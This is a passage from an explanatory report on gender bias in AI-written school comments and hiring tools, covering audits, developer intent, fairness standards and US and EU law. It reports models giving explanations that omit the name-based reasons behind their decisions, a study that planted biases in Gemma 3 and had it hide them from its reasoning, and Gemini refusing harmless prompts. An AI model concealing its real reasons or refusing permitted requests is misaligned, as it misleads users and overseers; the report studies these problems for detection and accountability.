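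Reading the model's reasons may not help either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case it accepted Tamika Williams, citing her transferable government experience, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would have had little reason to object, though the study did not test human reviewers.

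A school is more likely to find a pattern if it pools comments from many classes, or submits a sample of records under both girls' and boys' names. Alexander and colleagues suggest software that alerts reviewers to gendered language in a letter. Similar software could flag "lovely" in Emily's comment, though the teacher would still have to decide whether the description was true.

### What removing information can cost

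A name rarely helps a model judge schoolwork, so a teacher loses little by deleting it and adding it back to the finished comment. Other personal information can be useful. Tan and colleagues asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", and some of their labels described real needs, such as having a learning disability or still learning English. A model needs that information to adapt its explanations to the student. But these labels changed the wording several times as much as the female label did, and word counts can't show how much of the change was helpful and how much was stereotype. A teacher could describe the help a student needs instead of the student, for instance by asking for short sentences and definitions of difficult words, but the experiment didn't test this.

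Activities raise the same problem. *Small Changes, Big Impact* gives the example of a robotics club, which may hint at a candidate's background but also suggests technical interest that an employer could reasonably value. Alexander and colleagues warn that masking gendered words can hide an applicant's good qualities and important experiences and make sentences hard for people to understand.

Careful rewording can sometimes hide a student's gender without losing useful information. "Captain of the girls' robotics team" can become "captain of a robotics team", which keeps the evidence of leadership. But if Emily writes an essay about being the only girl in the club, no edit can hide her gender without removing the subject of the essay.

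## Whether outputs can reveal a developer's intent

A school that finds a chatbot consistently writes warmer comments about Emily than about James may ask whether anyone intended this. Developer intent means deciding that a model should treat people differently by gender, rather than failing to notice or correct that it does. A learned structural bias is a skew that a model picks up from patterns in its data or training process without anyone choosing it. Either can produce the same comments, and a developer can be partly to blame for a bias it didn't choose.

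### Four companies with the same model

Imagine that four companies, by different routes, release models that behave identically. All four models write warmer comments about girls.

| Company | What it did before release | Degree of intent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Told its raters to prefer warm comments when the student was a girl | Chose the different treatment |
| B | Ran a paired-name audit, saw the gap and released the model anyway | Knew of it |
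| C | Never ran an audit | Failed to test |
| D | Ran careful audits that missed the gap, because it appears only with a kind of prompt nobody had reason to try | Could not have foreseen it |

An auditor who sent the same records to all four companies would get the same results from each, because the companies differ only in what their staff decided and knew. Sending more records would not help the auditor distinguish Company A from Company D.

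*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes how US constitutional law distinguishes cases like those of Companies A and B. The test is whether an organisation chose a practice because of its adverse effects on a group or in spite of them. Company B may have regretted the gap but cared more about its release date.

The line between C and D depends on what a developer should have expected. Páez (2021), in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, starts from the legal idea that people answer only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This standard is hard to apply to opaque models. Selbst (2020) argues that without interpretable AI, it is essentially impossible to claim that anyone should have foreseen a particular error. Páez replies that by 2021 there was so much evidence of bias in hiring models that discrimination had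 become "foreseeable by default".

Both can be right because they address different things. A company that releases a report-writing tool in 2026 has little reason to be surprised that names might affect its comments, but it could still be surprised by a gap that appears only in comments about late physics reports. Cases like Company C were once common, at least in hiring. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2018 survey of hiring software by Bogen and Rieke, which found that bias testing was widely absent.

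### The developer, the software company and the school

A developer trains the model, a software company may build a product on it, and a school buys the product. Each can have a different degree of intent. Suppose the software company's stored prompt includes the line "Girls often lack confidence, so be encouraging." The software company has then chosen to treat girls differently, but the developer may know nothing about it, and the school may never have asked to see the prompt. A parent who blamed the developer for Emily's warmer comment would be blaming the wrong company, because the software company intended it.

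The three also differ in what they can do about a gap. Páez notes that an employer can modify its own screening model but not one it rents from another firm. A school is in the same position as an employer that rents, but it can still ask the vendor for test results, run a sample of records under girls' and boys' names, or keep names out of the prompt. Selbst describes most AI products as aids to human decisions, and asks how using them affects the care that the person deciding owes to others. A teacher who signs a report shares responsibility for its effect on the student, regardless of who built the software.

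### Where the accusation breaks down

The argument from outputs to intent usually has four steps:

1. The comments differ when the name changes.
2. The difference is systematic.
3. Systematic differences come from design.
4. So the developer meant it.

Step 1 requires only two printouts. Step 2 requires a proper audit, and there is still little evidence from school feedback about the effect of names alone. What follows assumes that an audit has found a real gap.

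Step 3 is true only in a sense that doesn't support step 4. Every output of an LLM comes from design in that people built the system, but the developer meant the gap only if somebody designed the gap itself. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between two algorithms, the trainer and the screener. Engineers write the trainer and give it data and a goal, and the trainer then produces the screener, which scores the applicants. Nobody writes the screener's rules. An LLM's habits of wording arise in much the same way, as did models' hiring preferences about the invented Tufa and Aima, preferences no developer could have planned.

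Barocas and Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, call algorithmic discrimination almost always unintentional, an emergent property of how the algorithm is used. "Almost always" is their judgement, not a count, and they were writing before chatbots. Deliberate discrimination is also possible. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* describes people who would use data mining to identify members of a protected group and then put them at a disadvantage.

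Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* explains that many US lawyers value claims based on unequal outcomes as a way of "smoking out" intent that would otherwise go unproven. If an employer keeps a test that excludes women, can't justify it and could easily use another, suspicion is reasonable because the employer chose the test. But a model can use "lovely" more often about girls without anyone choosing that, so an unjustified gap is also what a learned bias would produce.

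### What an audit does to three explanations

A small calculation shows how little an ordinary audit says about motive. Suppose an auditor has three explanations in mind and thinks them equally likely: the model learned the gap from data, the developer overcorrected for another bias, or somebody gave a deliberate instruction. Each explanation E gives some probability of W, the finding that comments about girls are warmer. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability of each:

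P(E | W) = P(E) × P(W | E) / P(W)

where P(W) is the sum of the products P(E) × P(W | E) for all three explanations. All the numbers below are invented.

| Explanation | Before the audit | Chance of warmer comments for girls | Product | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from data | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Overcorrection | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Deliberate instruction | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

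The products add up to 0.60, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A deliberate instruction is now the most likely of the three explanations, but its probability is still below one half. The audit did little to distinguish the explanations because all three would lead to roughly the same results.

Expanding the audit from 200 records to 20,000 wouldn't change this. It would make the auditor more certain that the comments are warmer, but every explanation already allowed for that. The starting probabilities matter much more. An auditor who began with 0.80 for learning, 0.15 for overcorrection and 0.05 for an instruction would end with 0.81, 0.13 and 0.06.

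Outputs are occasionally stronger evidence. If all 500 comments about girls ended with the same sentence about confidence, and none of the boys' comments did, a written instruction would be by far the best explanation, because learned associations usually change how often a word appears and seldom produce such a complete split. If the probability of that pattern is 0.2 with an instruction and 0.001 with either of the other explanations, the probability of an instruction rises from 0.33 to 0.99. Even then, the auditor wouldn't know whether the developer, the software company or the school had written it. The gaps that audits have found in school feedback, however, are mostly slight differences in how often ordinary words appear.

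An experiment with biases planted in real models supports the same point. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated test that changes one detail of an application, then checks whether the model's decisions shift and whether its written reasoning cites that detail as a reason. To validate the test, they put biases into the instructions of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025. In half of the 80 trials, they had the model keep the bias out of its reasoning. The test detected 85% of these hidden biases and got the direction right every time.

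The test also flagged gender in models that the researchers had not altered. Of seven models from 2025, it found an unstated preference for women in five when they screened job applicants, in five when they approved loans and in three when they decided university admissions. The admissions tests used invented applications with academic records and personal statements, and the gaps ranged from 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. The test gave the size and direction of each bias, but someone who saw only those results could not have distinguished the biases the researchers had planted from those already there.

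### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of an unwanted learned bias comes from hiring. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The tool penalized the word "women's", so an applicant lost marks for having captained a women's chess club, for instance, and it gave lower ratings to people who had studied at either of two women's colleges. An auditor who found this without knowing the tool's history might well have suspected that somebody had written a rule against women.

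According to five people familiar with the project, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations. It taught them to recognize about 50,000 terms from résumés that the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models gave little weight to skills that nearly every applicant listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". By 2015 the company had realized that the ratings for technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. Staff edited the programs to ignore the particular terms they had identified, but the models could still have found other ways to sort candidates. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

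The insiders' account is based on anonymous testimony rather than documents, and some of them may have wanted to protect their reputations. But the other facts are consistent with it. A company that wanted to exclude women would have had little reason to edit out the penalties, and the tool also performed poorly in ways unrelated to gender, often recommending unqualified people for all kinds of jobs.

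It is less clear how much the tool affected real applicants. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. Páez says the public learned about the tool only because someone inside Amazon talked, and treats this as an exception in an industry that seldom discloses the models it discards.

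### Google's image generator

Google did make a deliberate choice with its image generator, and still got results it said it hadn't wanted. In February 2024 it added a feature to its Gemini app that could create pictures of people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the images went viral for historical inaccuracy, showing people of various ethnicities where they didn't belong and often playing down or leaving out White people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launch.

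In Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned Gemini's image generator so that a request for, say, football players would show a range of people. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

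This is Google's account of its own mistake, and its two claims deserve different weight. The admission that staff tuned the feature for diversity is easy to believe because it was awkward for Google. The claim that nobody wanted the inaccurate pictures served Google's interests, but it is also plausible, since the pictures embarrassed the company and made the product worse. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning took place in training or through added instructions, but did distinguish the Gemini app from its underlying model, Imagen 2.

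The case concerned mainly ethnicity, but a gender correction could go wrong in the same way. If a developer trained a model to encourage girls in science, and it then also criticized them less for missing lab reports, there would be no good answer to whether the developer "meant it", because only the encouragement was intended. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that something similar caused the preference for women in their hiring audit, but they had no inside account to check this against.

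### Why a learned bias doesn't clear the developer

Tracing a model's bias to its training data explains how the bias arose, but not what the company knew or did about it. A company would therefore be wrong to argue that nobody is to blame because the model learned the bias from data.

Amazon's case shows how the answer about intent can change even though the bias is still learned from the training data. In 2014 the team may not have expected the tool to penalize the word "women's", although training on ten years of mostly male résumés carried an obvious risk. Once staff had seen the penalty in 2015, any further use would have been with knowledge of the bias. In the table above, a company in that position moves from row C or D to row B when it reads its own test results.

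Kleinberg and colleagues call the humans who build an algorithm its Achilles' heel, because they choose the outcome it predicts, the facts about people it may use and the examples it trains on. A developer who trains a model on a skewed set of school reports hasn't chosen to make it describe girls as lovely, but could have checked the reports first.

If only knowledge of bias counted against a company, its safest course would be never to run an audit. Páez proposes shifting the burden of proof, so that an employer would have to produce evidence of its efforts to avoid bias, and taking no precautions at all would count as a breach of care. That seems fairer than treating a lack of evidence as innocence, particularly for a large developer, which can run a paired-name audit for very little money. The rule is harder to apply to a primary school that has bought a report-writing tool and has no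 one who could design such a test.

### Records that would separate the explanations

The companies differ in what people decided and knew, so the useful evidence is mostly in their files. Stored prompts are the easiest to read. An instruction that mentions girls would nearly settle what its writer intended, while a prompt that never mentions gender leaves open whether someone introduced the bias deliberately in post-training. Rating guidelines can help answer that question and may also state the purpose. "Prefer warmer comments for girls" and "make sure girls get as much encouragement as boys" could lead to similar outputs, but only the first asks for unequal treatment.

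An investigator learns more from finding such a document than from failing to find one. Suppose the auditor who put the probability of a deliberate instruction at 0.39 searches the files. If the instruction was given, there is a 50% chance that the files contain such a document, since people also give instructions in meetings. If it wasn't, there is a 1% chance that they contain something that looks like one. Finding the document would raise the auditor's probability to 0.97, while not finding it would lower the probability only to 0.24.

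Training data can show whether a model could have learned an association from it. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after post-training and found that women's advantage in hiring grew about fivefold, a much bigger shift than Bone and colleagues found. The penalty for disabled candidates also more than doubled, which counts against a deliberate policy of favouring disadvantaged groups. Olmo 3's training data is public, so Wang, Shen and Thaler could search it for a reason. Safety examples advocating equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender. This is a correlation, but it could explain the penalty without anyone having intended it.

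Data is limited evidence of motive. Páez quotes a warning from Barocas and Selbst that someone could deliberately bias data collection or mislabel examples, and that the result would look identical to an accident. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the team's emails about why it chose that data.

Internal test results, with their dates and recipients, show what a company knew before release. Its response to a warning is also useful evidence, and outsiders can observe some of it. An auditor can report a gap, wait three months and run the same test again. If the gap hasn't changed, the company can no longer claim it didn't know, although outsiders may be unable to tell a failed repair from no attempt. If the gap has gone, the company probably didn't want it, or didn't want it once people knew.

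Kleinberg and colleagues are more optimistic than the calculation above might suggest. They argue that discrimination should be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a person, provided the law requires companies to store the training data and other components and open them to examination. Their main examples are programs that predict one chosen outcome, such as a salesperson's revenue. A chatbot's comment on Emily isn't based on a single target like that, so its records would be much harder to interpret, and outsiders seldom get access to them at present. Kim and Eisler, who are also optimistic about algorithms, write that "plaintiffs cannot challenge what they cannot see" and attribute the lack of successful lawsuits to this missing information.

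### Asking the model, or its makers

A chatbot's explanation of why it was warmer about Emily is weak evidence of its own reasons, let alone its developer's intent. Claude Sonnet 4's explanations of its résumé choices showed this problem, and Arcuschin and colleagues found it in loan decisions too. The model approved one application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, but mentioned religion in neither reply.

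Mentions of gender or race in a model's output don't necessarily show the reasons for its decision either. A race-related detail appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's replies, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's, but Grok's replies in loan decisions sometimes added that such details were irrelevant.

A question about the developer's motives is even harder for a model to answer, because it had no access to the developer's internal discussions. If asked whether its developer told it to be nicer to girls, it will generate a plausible answer from the wording of the question and its training text, which includes news stories about biased AI. A stored prompt is a partial exception, because it is in the model's input and the model may repeat it on request. The model may also garble or invent a prompt, so an investigator would have to compare the reply with the company's own copy.

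The developer's staff are a better source of evidence about intent than the outputs, but even honest staff can be wrong about their own motives. Kleinberg and colleagues describe experiments in which the psychologists Latané and Darley showed that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are around. The researchers later asked participants about this in every way they could think of, but the participants kept insisting that the other people had made no difference. A rater who preferred the warm comment for Emily might be just as sure that her name had no influence.

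## When a difference is unfair or unlawful

An audit may show that a chatbot writes differently about Emily and James, and someone may find out why. Whether either student has a reason to complain still depends on what fairness requires. At least three standards of fairness are in common use, and a model that meets one can fail another.

### Three standards applied to Emily and James

The invented comments at the start of this report both mention two late lab reports. Emily's comment calls her "a pleasure to teach" and asks for "a little more care with deadlines", while James's tells him to plan ahead.

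One standard is that the output should be the same whatever the name. Because an LLM's replies vary at random, this has to mean that every possible comment c on a record x is equally likely under either name:

P(c | x, Emily) = P(c | x, James)

If "lovely" appears more often for Emily over hundreds of replies, the model breaks this rule, even if the word does her no harm. The rule requires only equal treatment, so a model that gave everyone equally useless advice would satisfy it.

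Another standard requires girls and boys to get equal results on average. It compares real groups of students, whose records differ. The two comments meet this standard on scores, because they contain no recommendations and change no marks, but they fail it on warmth if other girls' comments resemble Emily's. A model that never received a name would also fail if the girls at a school handed in more work on time, because it would praise them more for punctuality.

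Under the standard of equal benefit, the comments should help Emily and James equally, but nobody can tell whether they will just by reading them. The difference in wording will have harmed neither student if both meet next term's deadlines. But if Emily takes "would be wonderful to see" as optional and hands in two more late reports, the kinder comment will have helped her less.

### When the standards conflict

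In an invented example, a model can write a gentle comment or a direct one about late work. Students who lack confidence fix the problem 60% of the time after a gentle comment and 40% of the time after a direct one. For confident students, the rates are reversed. In this example, 60% of girls and 40% of boys lack confidence.

| Who gets which comment | Girls who fix the problem | Boys who fix the problem | Girls who get a gentle comment | Boys who get a gentle comment |
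|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct for everyone | 48% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Gentle for girls, direct for boys | 52% | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| Gentle for students who lack confidence | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

If every student gets a direct comment, the name makes no difference and the average tone is equal, but boys benefit more. Choosing the comment by gender equalizes the benefit, but it breaks the rule about names and gives two fifths of each group the comment that suits them less. Choosing by confidence helps both groups most, and a confident Emily gets the same comment as a confident James, but the average tone of real girls' and boys' comments would still differ.

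Equal average tone therefore looks like the weakest of the three standards for feedback. A school presumably wants equal benefit, but that is hard to measure. Keeping the output independent of the name is much easier to check, and in this example it still allows the best policy.

### The case for personal feedback

Good teachers treat students differently. Tan and colleagues write that adapting feedback to a student may be preferable to "pedagogical 'blindness'", as long as the approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it. They cite research in which learners preferred feedback that showed personal knowledge of their work, and became discouraged when it implied that the teacher doubted they could improve. According to The Hechinger Report, many educators also believe that acknowledging students' identities makes them more engaged at school.

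The argument is strongest where confidence really does differ. The OECD's PISA surveys have found that girls tend to report less confidence in mathematics than boys with similar scores. A teacher who knows that a girl doubts her ability has good reason to word a criticism gently. On this view, making a model's feedback a little warmer for girls rests on a reasonable guess about their confidence, and at worst it gives a confident girl encouragement she didn't need.

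But a name is very poor evidence of what a student needs. In the table, choosing by gender raises the share of all students who fix the problem from 50% to 52%, while knowing each student's confidence raises it to 60%. Even the gain from choosing by gender assumes a large difference between girls and boys. A real record makes the name even less useful because it contains better evidence. For example, Emily's teacher wrote that she "asks good questions", which does not suggest a timid student.

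The models also showed little sign of responding to students' confidence. In the essay audit, they more often advised students labelled female to write "with empathy and understanding", while asking those labelled male for more evidence and reasoning. This advice differed in what it said the essay should contain, which would not help a girl who needed encouragement.

### Whether softer criticism harms learning

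It matters whether a comment softens a criticism or leaves it out, because a student can't act on advice she never received. Emily's comment still includes the fact that two reports were late. Leaving that out would be feedback withholding.

The idea comes from experiments on race. Croft and Schmader (2012) found that evaluators who worried about appearing racist held back critical feedback from minority students. Harber and colleagues (2012) asked 113 white teachers in American public schools to comment on a poorly written essay, supposedly by a Black, Latino or white student. Teachers gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the writer was Latino. They did the same for Black writers only when they had little support from colleagues and school leaders. For gender, Tan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuster, Narciss and Bilz (2021) as evidence that teachers may judge girls'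 work by lowered expectations.

These experiments measured what evaluators wrote and did not track how much students learned, so the harm is an inference, though a reasonable one. Tanya Baker, director of the National Writing Project, a US non-profit, told The Hechinger Report that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. The same concern would apply to girls if models give them less advice, but the word lists only partly support that.

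Warmth may well help students. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), Yeager and colleagues had teachers return critical comments on seventh-graders' essays. Some students also received a note saying the comments reflected the teacher's high standards and belief that the student could meet them. The note made students more likely to revise their essays, and in a second experiment it improved their final drafts. The effects were generally stronger for Black students. Every student got the criticism, so the result supports adding encouragement to advice but not replacing advice with encouragement.

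The feedback boys receive isn't necessarily the right standard, either. Mei Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models' default feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections. In the essay audit, that default was somewhat closer to the feedback for boys. If girls get the same advice in a friendlier form, boys may be the ones at a disadvantage.

No published experiment appears to have tested how gender differences in AI feedback affect learning. Tan and colleagues mention early studies in which LLM feedback increased students' motivation and revision, but those studies don't compare feedback generated for a girl with feedback generated for a boy. A researcher could generate both versions for every essay, remove the names, give each student one version at random and compare the revisions. If the difference in wording changed the quality of revisions by 0.1 standard deviations,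 the study would need about 1,570 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The differences in wording are slight, so the effect could easily be smaller.

### Small differences, many times over

Most of the gaps that audits have found are too small for a student to notice in one comment, but they can matter if they affect the same student repeatedly. Suppose Emily and James each get 120 comments over five years, in eight subjects three times a year. If a model leaves out useful advice in 10% of comments about girls and 5% of comments about boys, Emily would miss it about 12 times and James about six. Slightly warmer adjectives, by contrast, might have no cumulative effect.

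Small gaps also matter when a decision depends on a cut-off. The hypothetical gap used earlier, 0.12 marks out of 20, equals 0.06 standard deviations. If an advanced class takes the top 10% and one gender loses 0.12 marks, the share of that gender that qualifies falls to about 9%. Among 300,000 such students, about 3,000 would lose a place. Most of the others would lose nothing because they weren't near the cut-off.

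Human teachers make such errors too, but they don't all have the same bias, and a student with a biased teacher one year may have a fair one the next. Thousands of schools using one model would share its bias. This concentration already exists in hiring. According to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using software from one company, Workday. An error in one of every thousand would affect 1.1 million applications.

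### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A difference can be unfair without being unlawful. US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as sex. Disparate impact means that a practice produces unequal results for a group, as when a minimum height for warehouse workers excludes more women than men. People who bring a disparate impact claim don't have to prove intent, but in employment cases they have to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but may still lose if it refused an alternative that would have worked as well with less disparity.

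An LLM's unprogrammed reaction to a name doesn't fit clearly into either category. It resembles disparate treatment because the name alone changes the result. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court asked whether an employer would have made a different decision if the employee's sex had been different. A paired-name audit comes close to that test, although it changes the name rather than the person's sex. An employer also couldn't easily defend the difference as an accurate generalization about men and women. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension plan than men, even though women live longer on average.

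Claims of disparate treatment usually require proof that someone meant to discriminate. Intent can be hard to prove because a manager who trusts a vendor's scores may not know that names affect them. An employer that kept using the scores after seeing an audit that showed this effect would be in a weaker position.

A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, so it is the more practical one to bring. But courts developed disparate impact for rules that apply to everyone alike, such as height requirements, and a model that scores the same résumé differently for Emily and James isn't applying one rule to both. The claim also requires a measurable disparity, usually in who gets hired or promoted. No US court appears to have decided whether an LLM whose scores change with the applicant's name falls under disparate treatment or disparate impact.

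Tone is hard to challenge under either. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm had delayed deciding whether to make Ann Hopkins a partner, and one partner's written evaluation had advised "a course at charm school". The remark mattered because it helped explain the firm's decision. If a university rejected Emily after reading an AI-written reference full of words like "lovely", the wording might serve as evidence. An end-of-term comment that leads to no decision gives her little basis for a lawsuit.

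### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on AI hiring is still at an early stage after more than three years. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after companies that used its software rejected him more than 100 times. Sellers reports that many of the rejections arrived within minutes.

In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco allowed Mobley's claims of disparate impact against Workday to continue but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, according to Law and the Workplace's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss* (2024). The ruling suggests how judges may treat unintended bias, though it is one trial court's view of one complaint. The court also held that a software vendor can be liable as an agent of the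 employers that use its software.

The following year the court let people over 40 pursue the age claim together. Workday had argued that its tools might affect applicants differently from one employer to the next, but the court treated the use of the system "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as a single policy, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI bias lawsuit against Workday reaches next stage* (2025). The applicants' shared injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms, whatever their qualifications.

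Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in November 2025 Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs and sex-based claims under federal and California law. On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the California claims. Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, so state law can apply even to applicants who live and seek work elsewhere. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

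No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate against anyone. The company calls the claims false and says in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if the tools receive only information about qualifications, they could still be biased, because the wording of a résumé can signal gender. One of the surviving disability claims relies on similar indirect evidence, such as a pattern of medical leave.

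A May 2026 court order shows how hard it can be to find out what a company knew. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by the same three lawyers, reports that Workday may withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs. Attorney–client privilege protects the data because Workday's attorneys selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that mentioned the testing. The court did order Workday to hand over the workforce reports it files with federal agencies. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, and those reports bear on whether it knew of possible disparities. The lawyers advise other companies to arrange their bias tests as Workday did. If many do, outsiders will lose some of the best evidence of whether a developer knew about a gap.

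The case concerns scores, rankings and rejections, so a ruling for the plaintiffs would have little bearing on a model that rejected nobody but described women as warmer than men.

### Federal enforcement and schools

Mobley's case depends on private plaintiffs, because the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has since adopted a 2025–2029 plan that prioritizes disparate treatment, as AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* explains.

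The Justice Department has gone further, arguing in a legal opinion that courts should presume an employer's selection procedures are job-related. An AI tool that compares résumés with a job description would almost always have some plausible connection to the job, so this approach could defeat most claims against such tools. Former leaders of the enforcement agencies object, in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC rescinds 40 year old guidance*, that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and that the Supreme Court has for years enforced the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact together.

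The EEOC also plans to withdraw parts of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which tell employers how to justify a test that has a disparate impact. The law firm Ogletree reported in July 2026 that the agency projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, but had not yet issued a rule. Applicants can sue over disparate impact with or without the guidelines, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

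The main federal law on sex discrimination in schools is Title IX, which covers education programmes that receive federal money. Its regulations forbid schools from providing different benefits or services on the basis of sex, or providing them in a different manner, which is broad enough to cover feedback as well as marks. A complaint would be plausible if a school knew its software systematically gave girls less advice, but a few extra uses of "lovely" would probably not be enough.

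If the school neither knew about the bias nor intended it, the student's position is much weaker. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the equivalent law on race, and lower courts have generally applied the same reasoning to Title IX. A student harmed by accidental bias would therefore depend on federal officials, who have orders to give such cases low priority.

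### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires audits whether or not anyone has complained. An employer or employment agency can't use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

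impact ratio = selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, but many employers compare the result with 0.8, a rule of thumb from the same federal guidelines that the EEOC plans to withdraw in part.

The ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. If 52% of men and 47% of women pass, the ratio is 0.90, which looks acceptable. If 12% of men and 7% of women pass, the gap is still five percentage points, but the ratio is 0.58.

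These audits usually use data on real applicants, so they check whether average results are equal, not whether changing a name changes the output. A tool that marked women down could have a ratio of 1 if the women who applied were better qualified than the men, and a tool that ignored gender could have a low ratio if the women were less qualified. Combining results for different jobs can also hide gaps that favor men in some jobs and women in others. Gaebler and colleagues observe that recent regulations require audits of LLMs without clear guidance on how to conduct them. New York's calculation doesn't include tone, and the law doesn't apply to assessments of school students.

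### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating AI assessment in schools, but the relevant rules are not yet in force. It classifies certain uses as high-risk and requires their providers to detect and correct bias, among other duties. For the uses listed in its Annex III, which include education and hiring, these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

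A company that lawfully put an AI system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Act has separate rules for systems intended for public authorities, and these rules could matter for state schools.

The European Commission treats hiring software that screens CVs or draws up shortlists as high-risk, even for apprenticeships. In education, the classification depends on what the output is used for. The high-risk systems listed in the Commission's *Education and vocational training* include those that propose grades for work counting towards a final evaluation. They also include a learning assistant that reports on each student's strengths and weaknesses at the end of a unit, because teachers use those reports when they decide grades. The document excludes several tools that only give feedback,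 such as one that corrects pronunciation.

By this reasoning, a chatbot that drafts Emily's comment after her teacher has settled the grades would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. This is arguable, because Annex III, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when schools use those outcomes "to steer the learning process". A comment that led a teacher to put Emily in a different group might fall under that phrase even if it never affected a grade.

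For high-risk systems, the duty to look for bias covers text as well as numbers, wherever the bias is likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A provider whose product writes both marks and comments would therefore have reason to test both. Consistently leaving advice out of girls' comments would be easier to bring within this duty than using warmer adjectives. The Act doesn't specify how large a difference in wording would have to be to fall under the duty.

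The 2026 amendment also lets more companies and organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These include providers of systems outside the high-risk category, though the amendment doesn't oblige them to look for bias. They rarely need this permission to check for gender bias, because EU data protection law doesn't class a person's sex as sensitive data, and a paired-name audit can use invented students.
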